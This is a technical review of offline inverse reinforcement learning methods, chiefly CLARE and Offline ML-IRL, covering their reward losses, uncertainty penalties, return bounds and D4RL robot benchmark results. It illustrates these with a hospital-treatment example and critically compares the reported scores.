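The plain alternative is to run maximum-entropy IRL inside a dynamics model $\hat P$ fitted to the log. Errors in the model distort the reward. Suppose treatment stabilizes 80% of real patients but only 50% of simulated ones. A policy that copies the doctor exactly will produce fewer stable patients in the model than there are in the log, so the next update raises the reward for stability, even though nothing about the doctor's preferences justifies the increase.

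Yue and colleagues reject this approach partly because Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) argue in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* that fitting a model to demonstrations alone is feasible only for very small or discrete state spaces. Auxiliary data weaken this objection by covering actions the expert avoids.

To test the plain approach, Yue and colleagues built a baseline called MOMAX, which keeps the ordinary reward update but trains the policy with COMBO, an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021). COMBO lowers Q-values on model rollouts and raises them on logged data, so MOMAX's value estimates were already pessimistic. MOMAX still failed, scoring at most 114 in twelve tests on robots whose experts scored between about 3,600 and 10,700.

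The reason for MOMAX's failure is less clear. Even with 10,000 expert transitions on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, it scored 23, while behaviour cloning scored 1,666. This could reflect a poor match between its two components or a lack of tuning. Zeng, Li and colleagues later obtained good results by combining the ordinary reward update with a different pessimistic policy step (*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, 2024). MOMAX's low score is therefore evidence only against its particular combination, and other methods that leave the reward update unchanged may still work.

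### The CLARE loss

CLARE alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy. For the current policy $\pi$, it chooses the reward that minimizes

$$L(r)=Z_\beta\,\mathbb E_{\hat d^\pi}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{\tilde d^E}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{\tilde d^D}[\beta(s,a)\,r(s,a)]+Z_\beta\,\psi(r).$$

Here $\hat d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure in the learned model, $\tilde d^E$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the expert data, and $\tilde d^D$ is their distribution in the whole log.

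- $Z_\beta\,\mathbb E_{\hat d^\pi}[r]$ lowers the reward wherever the policy goes in the model.
- $-\mathbb E_{\tilde d^E}[r]$ raises the reward on expert data.
- $-\mathbb E_{\tilde d^D}[\beta r]$ adjusts the reward on each logged pair, upwards if its weight $\beta(s,a)$ is positive and downwards if it is negative.
- $\psi(r)$ penalizes large rewards. The experiments used $r^2$.

The factor $Z_\beta=1+\mathbb E_{\tilde d^D}[\beta]$ balances the upward and downward adjustments. If every weight is zero, the loss is the ordinary maximum-entropy IRL loss. The policy step maximizes the updated reward plus an entropy bonus inside the model.

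Yue and colleagues prove that this procedure steers the policy's occupancy measure in the model towards the target

$$\frac{\tilde d^E+\beta\,\tilde d^D}{Z_\beta}.$$

The weights therefore determine which behaviour CLARE imitates.

They also shape the reward. Let $q$ be a pair's share of the target, $p$ its share of the rollouts, and $m$ its share of the pooled log and rollouts, over which the implementation averages $r^2$. With $Z_\beta=1$, a reward function flexible enough to treat each pair separately minimizes the loss at

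$$r=\frac{q-p}{2m}.$$

A pair that makes up 30% of the target, 10% of the rollouts and 20% of the pooled data gets a reward of 0.5. A pair that is missing from the target but makes up 10% of the rollouts and 5% of the pooled data gets a reward of −1.

A state-action pair that appears in neither the log nor the rollouts has no term in this loss, so the network extrapolates its reward. Rollouts start from logged states and last five steps, so CLARE penalizes only pairs that some policy reached during training within five simulated steps of the log. A later, less constrained policy could reach pairs outside this set.

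The reward also depends on how closely the rollouts match the target. If they matched exactly, the reward would be zero everywhere, like the reward implied by ValueDICE. In CLARE, the entropy bonus and stored rollouts from earlier policies prevent an exact match.

### The return bound and the ideal weights

To choose the weights, Yue and colleagues bound how much worse than the expert a policy can be. Let $J$ be the discounted average reward per decision under the true reward $R$, with $|R|\le1$. For any policy $\pi$,

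$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\hat d^\pi}\big[D_{\rm TV}(P,\hat P)\big]+2D_{\rm TV}(\hat d^\pi,\tilde d^E)+2D_{\rm TV}(\tilde d^E,d^E).$$

The total variation distance $D_{\rm TV}$ is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. The bound adds the model's error in the regions the policy visits, the mismatch between the policy and the expert data, and the mismatch between those data and the expert's true behaviour. Collecting more expert data reduces the last term, but changing the weights cannot.

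The bound is loose for long horizons. With $\gamma=0.9$, an average model error of 0.01 adds 0.18 to the bound. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value used in the experiments, the same error adds 1.98, when the gap can be at most 2. The theory also assumes finitely many states and actions, but the robots in the experiments have continuous ones. In continuous spaces, a finite sample is always at the maximum distance from a smooth distribution, so the last term alone equals 2 and the bound gives no information about the gap.

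The bound applies to the policy's true return and does not involve the inferred reward. It therefore supports imitation, but it does not show whether the inferred reward is the expert's own or is safe for another policy to optimize.

Let $c(s,a)=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}D_{\rm TV}(P,\hat P)$ be the cost of model error at one pair, and $c_{\min}$ the lowest such cost. Moving 1% of the policy's decisions from pair $j$ to pair $i$ changes the model-error term by $0.01(c_i-c_j)$. If the policy previously matched the expert data, the move also adds 0.02 to the mismatch term. It therefore lowers the bound only if $c_j$ exceeds $c_i$ by more than 2. This gives three cases for the ideal target:

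- If $c=c_{\min}$, the pair keeps its share of the expert data and gets an equal part of whatever the target removes elsewhere.
- If $c>c_{\min}+2$, the pair gets no share, even if the expert often chose it.
- For costs in between, the pair keeps exactly its share of the expert data.

The corresponding weights $\beta$ are positive, negative and zero. With $\gamma=0.9$, the target drops a pair when its model error exceeds the lowest by more than about 0.11. With $\gamma=0.99$, the margin is about 0.01.

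The proof minimizes the bound over all distributions of states and actions, including some that no policy can produce. For example, if every patient arrives unstable and the model is inaccurate for every treatment of unstable patients, the distribution that minimizes the bound may omit those treatment decisions. But every policy has to make them, so the policy that CLARE learns may not achieve the minimum.

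### Computing the weights for ten transitions

An analyst with only a log doesn't know the true model error. CLARE replaces it with an estimate from an ensemble of neural networks. Yue and colleagues train seven networks to predict a normal distribution over the next state and keep the five with the lowest validation error. They take the largest predicted variance,

$$c(s,a)=\max_i\|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|_F,$$

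where $\Sigma_i$ is network $i$'s covariance matrix and $\|\cdot\|_F$ measures its overall size. They scale this estimate to lie between 0 and 1 and compare it with a threshold $u$ that the analyst chooses.

Let $D$ be the number of logged transitions and $D_E$ the number from the expert. If $N'$ transitions in the whole log are at or below the threshold and $N''$ expert transitions are above it, the weights are

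$$\beta=\begin{cases}\dfrac{N''D}{N'D_E}&\text{if }c\le u,\\[2mm]-\dfrac{D}{D_E}&\text{if }c>u\text{ and the transition is the expert's},\\[2mm]0&\text{if }c>u\text{ and it is auxiliary.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the log has four transitions from the doctor and six from trainees. The estimate is at or below $u$ for three of the doctor's transitions and two of the trainees'. Then $D=10$, $D_E=4$, $N'=5$ and $N''=1$.

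| Transitions | Number | Weight β | Share of the target, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's, at or below u | 3 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Doctor's, above u | 1 | −2.5 | 0% |
| Trainees', at or below u | 2 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Trainees', above u | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Each of the doctor's first three transitions has a share of $1/4+0.5/10=0.30$. The negative weight cancels the fourth transition's 25%, and CLARE spreads that 25% equally over the five reliable transitions. The weights average zero, as they do for any log with at least one transition at or below the threshold, so $Z_\beta=1$.

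The positive weight depends on how predictable a transition is, not on whether the trainee made a good decision. The doctor's fourth decision gets a negative reward if rollouts reach it, so someone reading the reward as an explanation could conclude that she disliked a treatment she chose.

Predicted variance is also an imperfect stand-in for model error, because it can be high even when the model is accurate. For example, if a drug's effect on blood pressure varies widely between patients, a model that has learned this variation perfectly will still predict high variance. CLARE could then drop the drug from its target because its effect is unpredictable. The benchmarks do not test this case because their simulated robots have deterministic dynamics.

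The variance estimate comes from *MOPO* (2020), an offline method for known rewards. MOPO's guarantee assumes a valid estimate of the model's error. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues tested how closely the variance estimate tracks the actual error. They trained policies that exploited flaws in a learned model, then replayed the rollouts in the true simulator. The rank correlation between estimated and actual error was 0.73 on Hopper and 0.58 on Half-Cheetah. An estimate that also counts disagreement between the networks did slightly better, at 0.79 and 0.61. They also found that successful uncertainty measures can be low far from the data, because they track errors in the dynamics more than distance from the data.

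CLARE computes its weights only at logged transitions, and the model has trained on most of these, so these correlations don't directly measure the model's accuracy on them. They still suggest that some transitions will fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Scores on D4RL

The main tests used 10,000 transitions from D4RL for each of four robots. These came either entirely from an expert or half from an expert and half from a medium-quality or random policy. The baselines were behaviour cloning, IQ-Learn, AVRIL, MOMAX and EDM, the energy-based imitation method of Jarrett and colleagues. The scores are true returns averaged over seven random seeds. The data column shows the return of the expert data in the last four rows and of the random or medium data in the other rows.

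| Log | Robot | Data | CLARE | Cloning | IQ-Learn | EDM | AVRIL | MOMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert + random | Walker2d | 2 | 2,874 | 18 | 257 | 166 | 101 | −525 |
| | Hopper | 18 | 1,892 | 110 | 524 | 179 | 178 | 1 |
| | Ant | −64 | 1,960 | −428 | −247 | −3,001 | 1,000 | 114 |
| | Half-Cheetah | −505 | 1,114 | −87 | 124 | −347 | −1,094 | −11 |
| Expert + medium | Walker2d | 3,496 | 3,613 | 1,674 | 1,677 | 176 | 184 | 20 |
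| | Hopper | 1,423 | 2,135 | 947 | 2,050 | 194 | 184 | 28 |
| | Ant | 3,969 | 3,879 | 2,146 | 222 | −3,002 | 1,001 | −33 |
| | Half-Cheetah | 4,668 | 4,889 | 2,375 | 2,958 | −298 | −1,196 | 0 |
| Expert only | Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 1,666 | 2,445 | 190 | 194 | 23 |
| | Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 1,436 | 2,854 | 193 | 184 | 35 |
| | Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 1,798 | 375 | −3,001 | 1,000 | 48 |
| | Half-Cheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 242 | 3,751 | −300 | −619 | 0 |

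CLARE scored highest of the six methods in eleven of the twelve tests, losing only to IQ-Learn on Hopper with expert data. Its lead was largest when half the logged data was random. On Walker2d it scored 2,873.8, compared with 17.8 for behavior cloning and −525.4 for MOMAX.

The comparison with cloning exaggerates the benefit of inferring a reward, because a clone trained to copy random actions along with expert ones will fail. An analyst who knows which records are the expert's has no reason to train it that way. When Zeng and colleagues trained a clone on only 5,000 expert transitions, it averaged 2,329 on Walker2d. That result removes most of the apparent gap, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Zeng and colleagues used complete trajectories rather than randomly sampled transitions.

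Other baseline results look unreliable too. On Half-Cheetah, cloning scored 242 with 10,000 expert transitions and 2,375 when medium data replaced half of them. EDM's formula sums over a finite list of actions, but these robots have continuous controls. On Ant, EDM and AVRIL scored almost the same whatever the data, which suggests that they learned little from the demonstrations.

CLARE also fell well short of the expert in several cases. With expert data alone, it scored 4,975 on Half-Cheetah, less than half the data's average of 10,749. In a separate test, Yue and colleagues fixed the medium data at 50,000 transitions and varied the amount of expert data. The Half-Cheetah score rose from 5,207 with 10,000 expert transitions to 7,866 with 20,000 and 10,930 with 50,000. This increase is consistent with the role of the expert sample in the return bound, but 50,000 transitions is a lot for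 a method meant for scarce demonstrations.

These returns come from the policy that CLARE trains alongside its reward. Yue and colleagues added a behaviour-cloning loss on part of the log to the policy step to speed up training, so a good score is not entirely due to the reward. Better evidence comes from a comparison using 5,000 expert and 50,000 medium transitions, where removing the weights $\beta$ hurt performance and made training less stable. Yue and colleagues also trained a fresh policy on the finished reward in the true simulator, which tests the reward more directly.

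### How conservative to be

A lower threshold $u$ makes CLARE more conservative because it removes more poorly modelled expert transitions from the target. At $u=1$, no transition exceeds the threshold and all the weights are zero. CLARE then reduces to ordinary IRL inside the model, apart from the cloning term.

Yue and colleagues conclude from one set of tests that performance improves as $u$ falls, but their tuning results do not show consistent improvement. They tried three values for each combination of robot and log. A value of 0.6 was best in nine cases and 0.4 in three. The least conservative value, 0.8, was never best, but it outscored 0.4 in half the cases. On Hopper with random data, for example, the scores were 1,187 at $u=0.4$, 1,841 at 0.6 and 1,508 at 0.8. Too low a threshold discards expert behaviour that the policy needs.

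For each experiment, they chose the $u$ with the highest score, so the tuning again relied on the simulator's true reward. Yu and colleagues argue that tuning with online rollouts contradicts the aim of offline learning, and they select the settings for their method, COMBO, from logged data and model predictions instead.

The choice of $u$ does not explain CLARE's lead, however. Even the worst of the three values outscored every baseline in ten of the twelve tests, all except Hopper with medium data and Hopper with expert data alone. A bad choice can still lower the score substantially. On Walker2d with random data, raising $u$ from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the score from 2,990 to 1,083.

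### Does CLARE imitate the worse policy?

Zeng and colleagues criticise CLARE for matching the joint distribution of all the logged data. They argue that the reward will lead the learner to mimic a poor policy when demonstrations are scarce and most of the log comes from that policy. They add that matching behaviour inside a learned model makes the reward sensitive to the model's errors.

The weights show when the objection applies. The share of the target that comes from auxiliary data is

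$$\frac{N''}{D_E}\times\frac{N'_B}{N'},$$

where $N'_B$ counts the auxiliary transitions at or below the threshold. In the ten-transition log this is $1/4\times2/5$, or 10%. If every expert transition is reliable, the share is zero however large the auxiliary set. CLARE does not, then, match all the data in every case.

But suppose the doctor treats rare conditions that the trainees never see, so the model is uncertain about three of her four transitions and confident about all six of theirs. The trainees' share would then be $3/4\times6/7$, or 64%. If the model were uncertain about all four of hers, CLARE would imitate only the trainees. The objection is strongest when demonstrations are scarce and come from unfamiliar states, and this situation is also a main reason for using auxiliary data.

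The benchmark scores are partly consistent with this. CLARE scored 2,858 on Walker2d with 5,000 expert transitions alone, and adding 5,000 random transitions barely changed the result. On Half-Cheetah, the same addition lowered the score from 1,714 to 1,114, while adding medium data instead raised it to 4,889.

That gain brought the policy close to the medium data's average return of 4,668. The scores on Walker2d and Ant with medium data were also within 5% of the medium policy's, as expected if CLARE had imitated that policy. On Ant and Half-Cheetah, however, CLARE scored about the same with 10,000 expert transitions and no medium data, so a similar return does not prove that the policy copied the medium behaviour. Copying seems more likely on Walker2d, where CLARE scored 4,991 with expert data alone and 3,613 with the mixture. But the mixture also had half as many expert transitions, which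 could explain some of the difference.

Zeng and colleagues later reported much lower CLARE scores on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d with far larger auxiliary sets. If the model were confident about the expert's transitions, the larger sets alone would not cause the lower scores, because the auxiliary share cannot exceed $N''/D_E$. Reporting $N''/D_E$ for each experiment would show how much of CLARE's target could have come from the worse policy.

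## Benchmark studies of uncertainty-penalized dynamics models

CLARE builds pessimism into the reward, whereas Offline ML-IRL (Zeng et al.) keeps the ordinary reward update of maximum-entropy IRL and builds pessimism into the simulated environment where the policy trains. That environment penalizes the policy for visiting state-action pairs that the dynamics model predicts badly, whatever their reward. The penalty comes from MOPO, the offline method for known rewards that also supplied CLARE's variance estimate.

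### The MOPO penalty

Let $J_P(\pi)$ be a policy's total discounted return under dynamics $P$, and $V^\pi$ its true value function. *MOPO* starts from an identity for the error in a policy's simulated return:

$$J_{\hat P}(\pi)-J_P(\pi)=\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)-P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

The model overstates a return only to the extent that it overrates the next states along the policy's simulated path. If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ in size, each inner sum is at most $\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\|\hat P-P\|_1$. Suppose that $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than the true error $\|\hat P-P\|_1$. Then planning inside the model with the reward

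$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

gives every policy a simulated return no higher than its true one.

For example, suppose the model predicts that treatment B stabilizes every patient, but it stabilizes only half. With $\gamma=0.9$ and values of 10 for a stable patient and 5 for an unstable one, the model overrates B by $0.9\times(10-7.5)=2.25$. The errors in the two probabilities sum to 1, so with rewards between −1 and 1 the theoretical penalty is 9. This penalty is safe, but it is four times the overestimate and could rule out B even if B were the better treatment.

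The policy $\hat\pi$ that is best under $\tilde r$ satisfies

$$J_P(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_\pi\Big(J_P(\pi)-2\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tu(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

MOPO's policy should therefore do about as well as whoever produced the log, since the model is most accurate on the logged data. In practice, the penalty $u$ is the predicted variance of an ensemble of networks, which doesn't guarantee this result, and the analyst tunes its weight $\lambda$. On a Hopper log that mixes expert and medium-quality data, MOPO scored 24, where an expert scores 100, while behaviour cloning scored 112. MOPO does better when the task requires behaviour outside the log. Given a log of a robot running and a new reward for jumping, it scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best logged episode.

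*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance when the log contains expert data. The choice of uncertainty estimate may partly explain this. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that MOPO's creators tried only one estimate, and that Lu and colleagues later tested others in the same algorithm.

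### Maximum likelihood in a penalized world

Offline ML-IRL poses two nested problems. The outer one looks for the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the expert's actions most likely:

$$\max_\theta\ L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi^E,P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The inner one defines $\pi_\theta$ as the soft-optimal policy in the learned model, with a penalty $U(s,a)\le0$ added to the reward:

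$$\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)+H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

Economists have long estimated transition probabilities first and then maximized the likelihood of choices, as in Rust's bus-engine study. ML-IRL adds an uncertainty penalty and neural networks to this approach. Kang lists the need to estimate transitions as one limitation of the older methods, but ML-IRL also has to estimate them.

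Differentiating $L$ directly would mean tracing how each change in $\theta$ alters the value of every state the expert visits. Zeng and colleagues replace $L$ with a simpler surrogate. Since $\log\pi_\theta=Q_\theta-V_\theta$, each term in the sum equals

$$r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}[V_\theta(s')]-V_\theta(s_t).$$

If the expert's next states followed $\hat P$, the values would cancel from one decision to the next and leave only the value at admission. They follow $P$ instead, so a remainder survives:

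$$L(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\pi^E,P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(r_\theta+U)\Big]-\mathbb E_{s_0}[V_\theta(s_0)]}_{\hat L(\theta)}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^E}\Big[\sum_{s'}V_\theta(s')\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The algorithm drops the remainder and maximizes $\hat L$, whose gradient is a difference between two discounted sums:

$$\nabla\hat L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi^E,P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

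For a linear reward, this is the expert's feature expectations minus the policy's, as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The penalty does not appear in the formula, but it affects the second sum by changing the policy.

1. Fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the logged transitions and compute $U$ from their predicted variances.
2. Improve the policy under the current reward plus $U$. The experiments ran MOPO for 20 simulated episodes in each round.
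3. Draw one expert trajectory from the log and simulate one trajectory of the current policy in the model.
4. Raise the reward along the expert's trajectory and lower it along the simulated one, using the gradient above.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Stopping the policy step early makes each gradient approximate. Zeng and colleagues prove that, after $K$ rounds with suitably small reward steps, the average squared gradient is of order $1/\sqrt K$ plus a term for errors in the Q-function. For a linear reward, any point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum, because $V_\theta(s_0)$ is a maximum of functions linear in $\theta$, which makes $\hat L$ concave.

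### Why coverage matters only where the expert goes

The true dynamics enter $L$ only through the expert's trajectories, so the remainder averages the model's error over the pairs that the expert visits. Zeng and colleagues bound it by

$$|L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,C_v}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^E}\big[\|P-\hat P\|_1\big],$$

where $C_v$ is the largest possible size of the soft value. A model can be wrong about treatments the doctor never gives without widening this gap.

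The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.9$, five treatments, rewards and penalties of at most 1, and an average model error of 0.01, the gap could be 3.2, or about 0.32 per decision. Lowering the probability of the doctor's choice from 90% to 65% reduces its log-likelihood by about the same amount.

The accompanying sample-size result requires a minimum number of records for every state-action pair the expert visits. A soft-optimal expert occasionally chooses every action, so the requirement covers every reachable pair. With 100 conditions, five treatments and a target error of 0.1, the formula gives about 81 million transitions at 95% confidence. Rarely visited pairs matter less only in the weighted average, where a pair that makes up a thousandth of the expert's decisions contributes a thousandth of its error.

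The bound also gives limited protection against errors in the learned model $\hat P$. It shows that $\hat L$ is close to $L$, but $L$ scores a policy that plans inside $\hat P$ with the penalty. If the model is wrong about an untried treatment, the same distorted reward scores well under both objectives. When some reward in the class reproduces the expert's policy exactly, a nearly maximal $L$ guarantees only that the learned policy closely imitates the expert's.

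The penalty can distort the reward even when the model is accurate. The likelihood depends on $r_\theta$ and $U$ only through their sum, so a flexible reward can cancel the penalty. Suppose a doctor chooses equally often between two treatments, A and B, that have the same consequences. The log rarely contains A, so its penalty is −2, while B's is −0.5. To reproduce her choices, the reward for A must be 1.5 higher than the reward for B. An analyst would conclude that she prefers A, and a soft-optimal policy trained on this reward without the penalty would choose A 82% of the time. CLARE has the opposite problem, because it gives low reward to uncertain choices that the doctor did make.

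### Scores on D4RL

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with 5,000 expert transitions, or five episodes. They trained the dynamics model on separate D4RL logs with the rewards removed. The medium log holds a million transitions from a partly trained policy, medium-replay holds all the transitions collected during a policy's training, and medium-expert combines the medium log with a million transitions from an expert-level policy. Behaviour cloning and ValueDICE used only the expert data, so their scores don't vary with the log. The scores are true returns averaged over six seeds. The comparison omits IQ-Learn because its results were unstable.

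| Log for the model | Robot | ML-IRL | Cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Hopper | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| | Half-Cheetah | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| | Walker2d | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Medium-replay | Hopper | 3,046 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,888 | 3,512 |
| | Half-Cheetah | 9,237 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437 | 12,175 |
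| | Walker2d | 3,995 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 292 | 5,384 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| | Half-Cheetah | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| | Walker2d | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

ML-IRL had the highest score in all six tests on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d. On Hopper it never came first, and with medium data it scored below all three baselines, although the standard deviations there ranged from about 330 to 720. *MOPO* had also reported a poor result on medium Hopper data, a score of 28 against behavioral cloning's 29, and attributed it to the narrow range of actions in that data. That explanation fits ML-IRL's result only loosely. ML-IRL used settings that Lu and colleagues had tuned for MOPO, and it reached 70% of the expert's return without being given the reward.

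The number of demonstrations had little effect on ML-IRL's score on Half-Cheetah. With the model trained on the medium log, ML-IRL scored 7,690 with 1,000 expert transitions, 7,641 with 5,000 and 7,706 with 10,000. Training the model on a different log raised the 5,000-transition score from 7,641 to 11,231. The coverage result predicts this improvement, since the medium log contains little data on how the robot behaves at an expert's speed.

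The comparison with cloning also partly reflects a difference in data. With the medium log, ML-IRL had at least 200 times as many transitions as the clone, and the medium-expert log included a million transitions from an expert-level policy. The results therefore don't isolate the value of inferring a reward. Zeng and colleagues also tested the inferred reward more directly by using it to relabel a different log.

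### Why CLARE scored so much lower

In its original paper, CLARE scored 4,889 on Half-Cheetah when trained on 5,000 expert and 5,000 medium transitions. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on 5,000 expert and one million medium transitions, it scored 841. They attribute the lower score to CLARE copying the weaker medium policy, which supplied most of the data.

Copying cannot explain CLARE's low score here, because the medium transitions that Yue and colleagues used had an average return of 4,668, more than five times that score. On the medium-expert log, CLARE scored only 623, even though half of the data came from an expert-level policy.

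*OffSim* (Ahn, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared CLARE with its own method, using 10,000 expert and 10,000 medium transitions.

| Robot | Yue and colleagues: 5,000 expert, 5,000 medium | Ahn and colleagues: 10,000 expert, 10,000 medium | Zeng and colleagues: 5,000 expert, 1 million medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 4,889 | 4,770 | 841 |
| Walker2d | 3,613 | 3,426 | 237 |
| Hopper | 2,135 | 2,558 | 3,015 |

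The two studies with balanced logs roughly agree, so the collapse on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d seems to come from the lopsided log or from how Zeng and colleagues set up CLARE for it. One possible cause is the threshold $u$. CLARE rescales its variance estimates to between 0 and 1, so a few extreme values among a million transitions could leave nearly all the others below any usual threshold. CLARE would then reduce to ordinary IRL inside the model, like the MOMAX baseline that scored close to zero. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, and it would not account for why CLARE did best on Hopper with the lopsided log.

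Zeng and colleagues report identical CLARE means and standard deviations for Half-Cheetah with medium data at 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, which suggests that one set of runs appears twice. Ahn and colleagues report a CLARE score of 4,975 on Half-Cheetah with 20,000 expert transitions. Yue and colleagues published the same score for 10,000, so the entry from Ahn and colleagues may be a copy.

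### Whose dynamics are being modelled

ML-IRL assumes the expert plans using the analyst's model and avoids whatever the analyst is unsure about. But a doctor who knows a rare treatment well has no reason to avoid it just because the hospital's log contains few cases of it. She may also be wrong about how well a common treatment works.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, separated three unknowns: the reward, the true dynamics $P$ and the expert's beliefs about the dynamics, $P_A$. Their method, SERD, fits all three by maximizing

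$$\sum_{\text{log}}\Big[\log\pi_{r,P_A}(a\mid s)+\log P(s'\mid s,a)\Big].$$

The demonstrator's policy depends on the reward and on their beliefs about the dynamics, while the recorded outcomes depend on the true dynamics. Changing a belief changes the predicted value of the state that follows a treatment, and therefore the treatment's Q-value, so choices are evidence about dynamics. If a doctor's other decisions show that she values recovery, her refusal to operate suggests that she expects the operation to fail, even if the log contains no operations.

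Choices alone can't separate beliefs from goals, though. Suppose a doctor makes a single decision, and her log-odds of treating equal her estimate of the success rate times the value she places on recovery. A doctor who expects 80% success and values recovery at 2.5 treats 88% of patients, and so does one who expects 50% and values it at 4. If the true rate is 80% and the analyst assumes that beliefs are accurate, the analyst will infer that the second doctor values recovery at 2.5. The analyst would then judge a new drug harmful if it always works but has side effects she values at −3, although by her own values it is worth giving.

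Herman and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their tests by assuming that the expert knew the true dynamics. The simulated expert crossed terrain taken from a satellite image, where moves succeeded 80% of the time in the open and 30% in forest. SERD estimated rewards and 45 transition parameters together. It predicted new expert behaviour better than both maximum-entropy IRL with a separately estimated model and relative entropy IRL, especially with few demonstrations. Its dynamics estimates were also more accurate, and the advantage carried over to a second satellite image. The expert was soft-optimal by construction. Every forest square also shared the same dynamics, so a few observations were informative about many places. The tests support joint estimation when the expert's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, but they do not show that SERD can detect mistaken beliefs.

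Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought joint estimation to continuous robots. They fit a single dynamics model, which stands for the expert's beliefs, by maximizing

$$\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[\log\pi_{r,\hat P}(a\mid s)+\lambda\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ represents how accurate the analyst thinks those beliefs are. Herman and colleagues tested this objective with $\lambda=1$. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that without the second term, the method could not distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs, and that the term only partly removes this ambiguity.

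A large $\lambda$ produces pessimism without any designed penalty. The model must then predict logged transitions well, so the remainder in the likelihood is negligible and the first term becomes ML-IRL's surrogate without $U$:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^E,P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tr(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{s_0}\big[V_{r,\hat P}(s_0)\big].$$

The method maximizes over the dynamics as well as the reward. Only the value at admission depends on the dynamics model $\hat P$, so the model learns to make that value low while still fitting the log. It can lower the value only where the log has little data to contradict its predictions, so it predicts bad outcomes there and the policy learns to avoid those regions. The algorithm alternates between training a policy in the model, updating the reward, and adjusting the model to lower the value of the policy's simulated actions.

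In the hospital, such a model would imply that the doctor hasn't tried a treatment because she expects it to fail. But she may have avoided it because of its side effects. If a trial later shows that the treatment works, an analyst who updates the dynamics and keeps the reward could recommend it, because the reward doesn't account for the side effects.

Wei and colleagues bound the gap between the learned and expert policies using the imitation error and the dynamics error, with the dynamics error weighted in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The bound requires a finite ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures. It also measures imitation error by $-\log\hat\pi$, which stays positive even for a perfect copy of a stochastic expert. They report that their algorithms outperformed earlier offline IRL methods on MuJoCo robots. The experts in these benchmarks are usually policies trained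 in the same simulator, so good scores are evidence of robustness to limited data but little evidence that a method can recover a human expert's mistaken beliefs.

### OffSim and later work

OffSim trains a reward and a transition model $T$ together and leaves the policy until afterwards. Its reward depends on the current and next states:

$$\min_r\max_T\ \alpha H(T)+\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\text{log},\,s'\sim T}[r(s,s')]-\mathbb E_{(s,s')\sim\text{log}}[r(s,s')]+\psi(r).$$

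Training raises the reward on logged transitions and lowers it on transitions the model generates from the same states and actions. The model is trained to maximize this reward plus an entropy term that keeps its predictions varied.

Both averages use the expert's own actions, so her choice of action never counts as evidence. Suppose the doctor always treats unstable patients and 80% of them recover. With a light penalty $\psi$, training ends when the model reproduces this recovery rate, which requires the reward for recovery to exceed the reward for staying ill by $\alpha\log4$. If only 20% recovered, staying ill would get the higher reward. The reward reflects how common a transition is, which can differ from what the doctor wants.

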